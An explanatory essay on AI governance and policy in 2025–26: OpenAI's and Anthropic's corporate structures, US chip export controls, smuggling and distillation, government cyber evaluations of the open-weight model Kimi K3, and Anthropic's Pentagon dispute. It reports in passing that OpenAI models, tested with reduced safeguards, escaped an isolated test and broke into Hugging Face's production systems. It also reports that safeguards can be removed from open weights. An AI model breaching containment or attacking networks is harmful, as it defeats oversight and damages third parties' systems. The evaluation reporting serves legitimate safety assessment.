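The directors could decide who ran OpenAI, and no law forced them to give in. *The New York Times* reported that one of them, Helen Toner, told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. But the directors could not make employees stay, and Microsoft would then have had most of the researchers, along with the computers and a licence to the existing technology.

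The episode is weaker evidence about AI safety than it first appears. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns. The directors also told the staff very little about their reasons. A board that had evidence of a dangerous model and was willing to show it might have kept more employees on its side. The staff also had leverage because OpenAI needed them, which may no longer be true if AI systems come to do most of the research.

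### The 2025 restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

Investors disliked the profit cap, and in December 2024 OpenAI proposed a conventional structure in which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer control the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, are responsible for protecting charitable assets and could have challenged the plan in court. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

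The restructuring took effect that October and made OpenAI's business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The profit caps disappeared, so the investor in the earlier example would now keep all $5 billion. The foundation also received a right to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Removing the caps was still a loss for the public purpose if AI proves as profitable as OpenAI expects, because the old structure reserved the largest gains for the nonprofit.

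Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, so Microsoft could not choose any directors even though it owned slightly more of the company than the foundation did. Microsoft's leverage came from contracts that gave it rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 and committed OpenAI to buying $250 billion of its cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

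The two attorneys general also set conditions on safety:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's.
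- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which makes it harder for them to act as a separate check. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but that with this overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. For most releases, an internal group assesses the risks, then Altman or a delegate decides. The committee would have to intervene against that decision. Aprill points out that OpenAI has to publish so little that outsiders can hardly judge how well this works.

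Musk asked a court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman. Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that $150 billion was at stake. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that in May 2026 the jury found Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk's own interests also complicated his defense of that purpose, because he owned a competing AI developer and had led a $97.4 billion bid for control of OpenAI in February 2025, which its board rejected.

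In June OpenAI, by then valued at $852 billion, filed confidentially for a possible share listing without setting a date. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that Altman published a long post alongside the announcement, arguing that AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments. The principle had barely changed since 2015, but Altman now ran one of those companies. The foundation still had its power over the company's directors in November.

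### Anthropic's trust and the November 2026 listing

Former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. It too is a public benefit corporation, though it never had a nonprofit parent. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form allows directors to consider the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. Anthropic's leaders did not think that was enough, so they created a trust with places for five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects and can remove four of Anthropic's seven directors.

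Zinner explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) that the trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. In late October they were a global health specialist, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a Harvard physicist, with one seat vacant. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, described the arrangement to Stokel-Walker as a gamble on the character of a few individuals, and noted that Anthropic's founders had helped select the first trustees.

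*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise against releasing it or replace directors, but they could not block the release themselves.

Even the trust's majority on the board has proved fragile. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston dates it to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust outnumbered the others. By October, the trust had lost that majority because one of its four board seats was vacant, which left three directors on each side. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force at the time.

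Anthropic's shares began trading in November. Before listing, the company created a single share for a body owned by its seven founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. Anthropic can sell more ordinary shares without reducing that percentage. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders.

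| Seats on the board | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Holders of common shares | All voting shareholders, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders |
| One | Investors with voting preferred shares | All voting shareholders, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders |
| Three | The trust | The trust |
| One | The trust | The trust, but a board committee can refer the choice to an employee vote |

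Outside investors thus lost the one seat they could fill. The last row matters most in a dispute. One of the trust's four directors is "designated", and the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve that director, or the director's removal without cause, and leave the decision to the employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage. With three seats for the founders and three for the trust, the employees could then decide which side had the majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's experience suggests that employees have great influence anyway, so it makes sense to give them a formal vote, though those who own shares are not neutral judges of a decision that would lower the share price.

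Outsiders cannot tell how easily the trust could be changed. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could alter the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. loops found no way to override the trust in the pre-listing charter, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. If that agreement still relies on a supermajority of general votes, none can form without the founders' 50.1%, so the listing made the trust safer from outside investors but more dependent on the founders' goodwill.

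After the sale, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, both in shares without a general vote. Like Microsoft at OpenAI, they own a large part of a company whose board they cannot choose. Their contracts to supply computing power give them rights that their shares do not. Zinner cautions that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

The listing and a private sale alongside it brought Anthropic about $117 billion after costs. The company has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year after September 2026. The founders are now well protected from shareholders who want higher profits, but the company still needs enormous revenue to meet these commitments.

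### Can a company bind itself?

Internal rules help when directors want to turn down money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, cited Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Musk's offer was so far above the value estimated by the directors' advisers that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern. Similarly, Anthropic's directors could delay a profitable model without fearing that angry investors would vote them out.

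This protects only leaders who already want to show restraint. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit is costly. She also asked whether American companies would loosen their safeguards if Chinese competitors offered models with fewer restrictions. A company that holds back alone loses customers, and the public may gain little if a competitor releases something similar a month later. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also reads it as a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to improve its own AI. A trust with a secure majority would face the same competitive pressure, which is one reason developers have turned to joint commitments.

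Much of the support for outside authority comes from what happened at OpenAI. Its safety committee could already delay releases before 2025, but the board had granted that power and could have withdrawn it. The attorneys general made the power a commitment to the state. They also kept the nonprofit in control after OpenAI's own leaders had proposed ending that control. Internal rules did not achieve this, but the attorneys general still relied on OpenAI's committee to judge whether a model is safe.

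Their method would be difficult to repeat elsewhere. They had leverage because OpenAI began as a charity, which Anthropic never was. Delaware law allows only shareholders of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, not customers or the public, to sue over how it balances profit and purpose. Those shareholders must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough, so the listing made it possible for far more investors to sue. Even the strictest conditions on OpenAI do not slow Google or Moonshot, so only an authority with power over all the leading developers could remove the competitive reason for breaking a promise.

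## Chip export controls and open-weight models

No government has authority over both OpenAI and Moonshot, so none can make all the leading developers slow down together. The United States can influence who receives the best chips, and since October 2022 it has tried to keep them from Chinese companies. Several of those companies have released the weights of their strongest models for anyone to download. The American controls are meant to keep the number of groups with powerful AI small, while the Chinese releases increase it, and people who worry about AI disagree about which is more dangerous.

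### Why governments can control chips

Chips are easier to regulate than the other inputs to an AI model. Data, algorithms and skilled people cross borders easily, and data and algorithms can also be copied. Because a chip is a physical object, blocking a sale keeps that chip from the buyer. A large cluster is hard to hide, since it fills a warehouse and draws as much electricity as a town. Officials can count chips and rate their speed, so a law can set a numerical limit. So few companies make advanced chips that a rule binding them covers almost the whole supply.

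*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Only a handful of firms supply the memory for AI chips and the lithography machines used to make them, so new production is fairly easy to track. Chips already sold are much harder to track. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Chip controls can therefore delay a rival's next model far more easily than they can stop anyone from using a model that already exists.

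Better algorithms weaken any limit on chips. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years. At the fastest, it would take about 170 after one year. The range is too wide to tell whether a limit set now would work for years or only for months.

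### American policy since 2022

The first controls came on 7 October 2022. According to WITA's *U.S. Export Controls Against China* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export law, restricted both advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Without the equipment restrictions, China could replace the missing chips with its own. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* judges that a Dutch ban on exporting the most advanced lithography machines should keep China from producing the two newest generations of chips.

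*The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts how Nvidia responded to each limit on chips by designing a product just below it, first the H800 and then the H20. BIS kept closing gaps in the controls, and in November 2023 it required a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China, even when they operate elsewhere. That rule still applied in 2026, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that in December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data fast enough to keep them busy.

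The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It would have sorted all countries into tiers with different access to chips, to stop Chinese buyers from getting them through third countries. According to Hogan Lovells (2025), it also placed controls on the weights of closed models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes that decision partly to protests from industry and from allied countries, which would also have needed licences.

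Washington then allowed more chip sales to China for a while. In August 2025 it approved sales of Nvidia's H20 in return for 15% of the proceeds, and in December President Trump approved the much more powerful H200 for a 25% share. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the H200s had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. The arrangement gave the government a financial interest in sales it was supposed to restrict. The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, found that direct talks between Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appear to have played a role in the H20 approval.

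BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new approach into law in January. Officials now consider each such sale on its merits instead of presuming they will refuse it. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) names the H200 among the eligible chips and lists the conditions, including testing in the United States and checks on who uses the chips remotely. The Federal Register text also caps sales of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States.

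That cap is a ratio, so it rises as American customers buy more. If they bought a million H200s, Chinese customers could buy half a million. An H200 performs about as many operations a second as an H100, so those chips would come close to the 0.6 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates SpaceXAI had in December 2025.

In November 2026 the policy tightened again. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that supplies them with a significant amount of compute. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's rating is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the limit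 works out at roughly 750 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ (2,000 × 8) = 750

That is far too few to train a frontier model, but enough to run one for many customers. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social media companies. It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer belongs to an American company.

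The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The United States therefore has no general rule on exporting weights, although it had used export law against two Claude models in June. Oddly, a Chinese company may buy H200s for use in China with a licence, while a Malaysian data centre needs permission to acquire chips that it will use to rent the same company more than about 750 H100s' worth of compute.

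Few of the people affected by the rule had any say in it. It took effect the day it was published, with 60 days for comments afterwards. Although it appeared under BIS's name, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it, according to BIS (2026). Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export law. Malaysia can refuse to cooperate, but it would face consequences. The official case for the rule is national security, and it does not address how much power any one country should have over AI.

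### Smuggled and rented chips

In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of Nvidia's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

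Sales records are a poor guide to where chips end up. In Nvidia's 2025 financial year, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18% of revenue, but shipments there accounted for less than 2%. This gap doesn't prove smuggling, since many firms handle their invoices in Singapore for convenience.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. OpenAI's entire fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so by this estimate smuggling has given China well over half as much compute as a leading developer has. Epoch AI's figure for China's share of the world's AI compute, just over 5%, excludes these chips.

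Nanos and colleagues draw their public evidence from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of that gap arises because Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A server that goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia is therefore recorded by Taiwan as an export to Malaysia and by China as an import from Taiwan. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues conclude that the trade includes many AI servers, and put its value at $11 billion or more in 2026.

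The two estimates don't match closely. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion. Even if servers made up only half of that, 1.5 gigawatts would mean about $30 billion of hardware, nearly three times what the trade figures show. Earlier shipments could explain some of the difference. Nanos and colleagues also rely on private sources, but their firm sells this kind of data and outsiders cannot check all of it. Huang's admission establishes that smuggling happens, and the prices suggest it is large, but the 1.5-gigawatt figure is much less certain.

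Renting chips has been simpler than smuggling them, and some renting remains legal. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may still build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad. The November rule had quick effects elsewhere. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans.

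Enforcement still depends heavily on private companies. The licence requirement applies when a seller has "knowledge" that the chips will serve a Chinese customer above the limit, which could give sellers a reason not to ask. BIS tries to prevent this by requiring sellers to investigate their customers, including any indirect owners. A front company that hides its owners could still pass these checks, so the controls need inspectors and reliable records as well as a strict rule.

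### Distillation

Chinese developers can also benefit from American compute without obtaining the chips. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It might send the stronger model a hundred thousand difficult programming problems, keep the answers that work, and train its own model to produce similar answers. The developer never sees the stronger model's weights, but it avoids much of the expense of finding good solutions by trial and error. Companies routinely distill their own large models to make cheaper ones, but there is a dispute over distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

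Early in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling their models on a wide scale. The White House made similar accusations in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that the copying can strip out safeguards. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said that Beijing takes intellectual property protection seriously, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

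That September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), went further and named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory on distillation. According to the advisory, these companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) in millions of requests since at least late 2024, and the Chinese government probably knew. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They got around geographical restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations". They also spread their requests over many providers so that no single company would see the pattern.

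The volume of text is too small to support the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". Developers train the largest models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion would be a fraction of 1%. Those tokens could still matter a lot in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason and use tools, because good examples are scarce there. But training a model of Kimi's size also takes a developer's own researchers and many chips, so distillation is more likely to be one part of the strategy than its core.

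Distillation still weakens the chip controls, because competitors can train their own models on the outputs of each improved model that an American company sells. The company could restrict its service, but it would lose customers, and the intermediaries would look for other ways to get access. But a developer that relied mainly on copying would have trouble overtaking the company it copied, and would fall behind if it lost access.

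### What Moonshot gave away with Kimi K3

In November 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model, but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. Moonshot introduced the much larger Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its weights by 27 July. In the meantime, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

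The first test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets toward turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in June. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it in about 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

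For the second test, the evaluators built a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts. The two strongest closed models had finished it in six and seven of theirs.

A model with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 44% could plausibly succeed once in ten attempts, so "10%" is a very rough estimate. The evaluators called their results preliminary, partly because the way K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run. K3's overall cyber rating comes from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones, since it contained a deliberate route for the attack, had nobody defending it and did not penalise actions that would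 set off an alarm. The evaluators concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody told it to and gave it initial access.

The American models were tested with their safeguards off to measure their maximum capabilities, but ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, and anyone with a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards. A criminal may therefore have to choose between a stronger model that often refuses and a weaker one that doesn't, so the difference in test scores overstates the protection that closed models' lead provides.

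Neither institute could stop the release, though they could warn the people it might affect. Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. One company in Beijing had made the decision for everyone who might use the model or be harmed by it.

Downloading K3 is much easier than running it. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up 4 bits, a common compressed format, the weights alone fill 1.4 terabytes, because 8 bits make a byte:

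2.8 × 10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 18 of them. AI servers usually contain eight, so the model needs three servers with 24 chips in total, and the half-terabyte left over is working memory for users' requests. At about $400,000 a server, the typical price Nanos and colleagues found in the trade data, the three would cost $1.2 million before electricity and staff. A hospital group, a university or a criminal gang could afford that or rent the equivalent, but most individuals could not. Training a new frontier model costs hundreds of times more.

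K3 is part of a wider trend of open models getting closer to closed ones at hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on short hacking tasks and simulated networks, and Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI found the gap had shrunk that year. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Chinese models still trailed American ones. Chip controls may have slowed Chinese developers, but nobody can observe how far they would have got without the controls, and smuggling, rented compute and distillation make the effect harder to estimate.

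### Does open release limit power or spread danger?

Open weights remove one of the conditions that Davidson and colleagues consider most dangerous, a small group's exclusive access to the best AI. They also protect users from being cut off, though Woodward and Rogoyski warn that this protection is more exposed to politics than people usually assume. Huang told the Senate that open models help researchers examine AI and make it safer. He has a commercial interest in open models, because everyone who runs one needs chips, but independent researchers do need access to weights for some kinds of safety work.

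An open release makes the quality of AI more equal but does much less to equalize how much AI each party can run. With 24 chips for each installation, the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI could run more than 70,000 installations of K3. A hospital with three servers could run one. If power comes from commanding a huge AI workforce, as in the coup scenarios, giving everybody the same model still leaves the owners of the largest clusters far ahead. Open weights therefore offer less protection against those owners' larger AI workforces than against being refused service.

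Opponents of open release stress that nobody can undo it. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If a closed model proves too dangerous, a government can order its developer to switch it off. With an open model, officials would have to find every cluster able to run it, possibly in countries that refuse to help. Deleting the model would not reassure rival states either, because a state cannot easily prove that it has kept no copy.

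The July tests did not show that K3 belongs in that category, but an attacker does not need a reliable model. Someone who tried K3 on a hundred networks as weak as the simulated one, and had a way into each, might succeed in about ten. Real networks are often better protected. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that AI attacks so far have mostly exploited basic failures, such as default passwords, which organisations can fix without AI.

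Open-weight models also help defenders against cyberattacks. In July 2026, OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards in a test meant to be isolated, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight off the intrusion. If it had depended entirely on a closed provider, that provider's safeguards or business decisions could have hindered its response.

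While open models trail closed ones, companies can use the stronger closed models to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can exploit them with a freely available model. Chip controls that lengthened this delay would make open releases safer. The benefit disappears if defenders cannot get the closed models or don't use the time to make repairs. It would also be small for dangers that have no quick fix, such as help with biological weapons, so the case for keeping a capable model closed is stronger there.

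### Where a lead in compute lasts

Whether the gap eventually closes may depend on how people measure it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer that spends a fixed amount on training with one whose spending grows exponentially. Better chips and algorithms make both developers' effective compute grow exponentially, but the second developer's grows faster. Fogelson and colleagues ask whether the difference in performance shrinks to zero in the long run.

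The follower eventually catches up on any measure with an upper limit. A test score cannot exceed 100%, for example, so the leader's progress slows near the top. A lead can last on a measure without a limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, but only if the measure grows fast enough. Under mild conditions, it must grow at least as fast as log(log *C*), where *C* is effective compute, which is an extremely slow rate. If a measure grows even more slowly, the follower will catch up even though the measure never stops rising.

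The same two models can give opposite results. Suppose both start out failing 16% of tasks, and the leader halves its failure rate every year while the follower takes two years to do the same.

| Year | Follower's success rate | Leader's success rate | Follower's tasks per failure | Leader's tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 92% | 96% | 12.5 | 25 |
| 4 | 96% | 99% | 25 | 100 |
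| 8 | 99% | 99.94% | 100 | 1,600 |

By the eighth year the success rates are less than one percentage point apart, and a person who checks every answer would hardly notice the difference. But the leader's model is sixteen times as reliable, which matters to a company that wants to leave thousands of tasks unsupervised. Fogelson and colleagues therefore expect capability to become concentrated in some areas and widely available in others. They argue that policymakers need to find out which measure matters in each area before choosing a policy.

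Their theorems describe the very long run, so they can't be used to predict whether catching up takes two years or twenty. Moonshot's spending also isn't fixed, so it may follow more closely than the small developer in the model. Even so, the distinction between tasks with a ceiling and tasks without one helps with the dispute over open weights. Breaking into a neglected office network has a ceiling, since an attacker who is already inside gains little from a better model. Defeating an opponent who also has advanced AI has no obvious ceiling, because each side gains from being better than the other. If that is right, cheap open models will eventually let many people attack weak targets, while the ability to overpower a well-equipped rival stays with whoever has the most compute. Repairing known flaws also has a ceiling, so ordinary defenders would catch up too, if they had the staff and money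 for the repairs.

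## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, the US government came into conflict with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, because the company would not let the armed forces use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that operate without human control. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and military contractor. Two courts have since reached different conclusions about how much of the government's response was legal.

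### The contract and the two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Pentagon staff used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers with looser terms than the public one. Those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited the two uses that later caused the dispute.

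In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. He also argued that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, if an agency may lawfully buy records of where people's phones have been, a few analysts could use them to follow a few suspects, but an AI system could follow everyone in the data, and a promise to obey the law would not prevent that.

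Nothing in the software enforced these limits. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude, or alter or shut off a model once the department had installed it. If officers had broken the terms, the company would probably have found out only from a leak or a contractor.

The department nevertheless saw the limits as a threat to its control of operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also cited an episode involving Palantir, a military software contractor. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei later assured the department that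 Anthropic had no objection to that use. An officer planning an operation could still reasonably worry about a supplier that raised such concerns.

### The ultimatum

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct companies' production for national defence. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government could not do without it.

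Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Agencies not involved in the dispute, including the housing finance regulator and the government's personnel office, began cutting off Claude that day.

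Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked staff memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, so his description is poor evidence of what OpenAI conceded. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees, who signed in a personal capacity.

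### What the label does to a supplier's customers

A supply-chain risk designation normally protects the government from equipment that an enemy might have tampered with. Officials can use it to exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for barring a contractor, and to make other contractors exclude that supplier too. Hegseth designated Anthropic under both a 2010 law (now section 3252 of the military code) and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

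Hegseth's post would have required a company that builds drones for the army and also sells crop-spraying drones to farmers to stop using Claude altogether, even to answer farmers' emails. The formal designations were narrower. By the Justice Department's account of section 3252 to the court, recorded in Wiley Connect's *ICYMI: Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the drone maker could not hire Anthropic as a subcontractor on the army's systems, but it could use Claude in its farm business. It could even use an ordinary Claude licence to write software for the army. The designation under the 2018 law goes further, because it stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, as MeriTalk reported in April.

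| Measure | What it required | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | All federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology | District court ruled against the agencies that carried it out |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Military contractors end all business with Anthropic | Struck down; the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Designation under section 3252 | No Anthropic products in national security systems | Set aside on 27 August |
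| Designation under the 2018 law | No Claude in the department's systems or in contractors' work for it | Upheld on 25 September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Before lawyers had sorted out these differences, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner switched to another model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Trade associations told the court that contractors didn't know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude's help.

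Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, so the estimated loss for 2026 was at least twenty times the contract's annual value. Nobody has tested Anthropic's estimate, because a court blocked most of the measures within a month, but keeping the two clauses would have been expensive even if the loss were a tenth as large.

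### Two courts, two laws

On 9 March, Anthropic sued in two courts. It challenged most of the measures in a federal district court in California. The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that challenges under the 2018 law go directly to that court.

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures challenged in her court, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or maliciously subvert a system. Lin held that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary under that section. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

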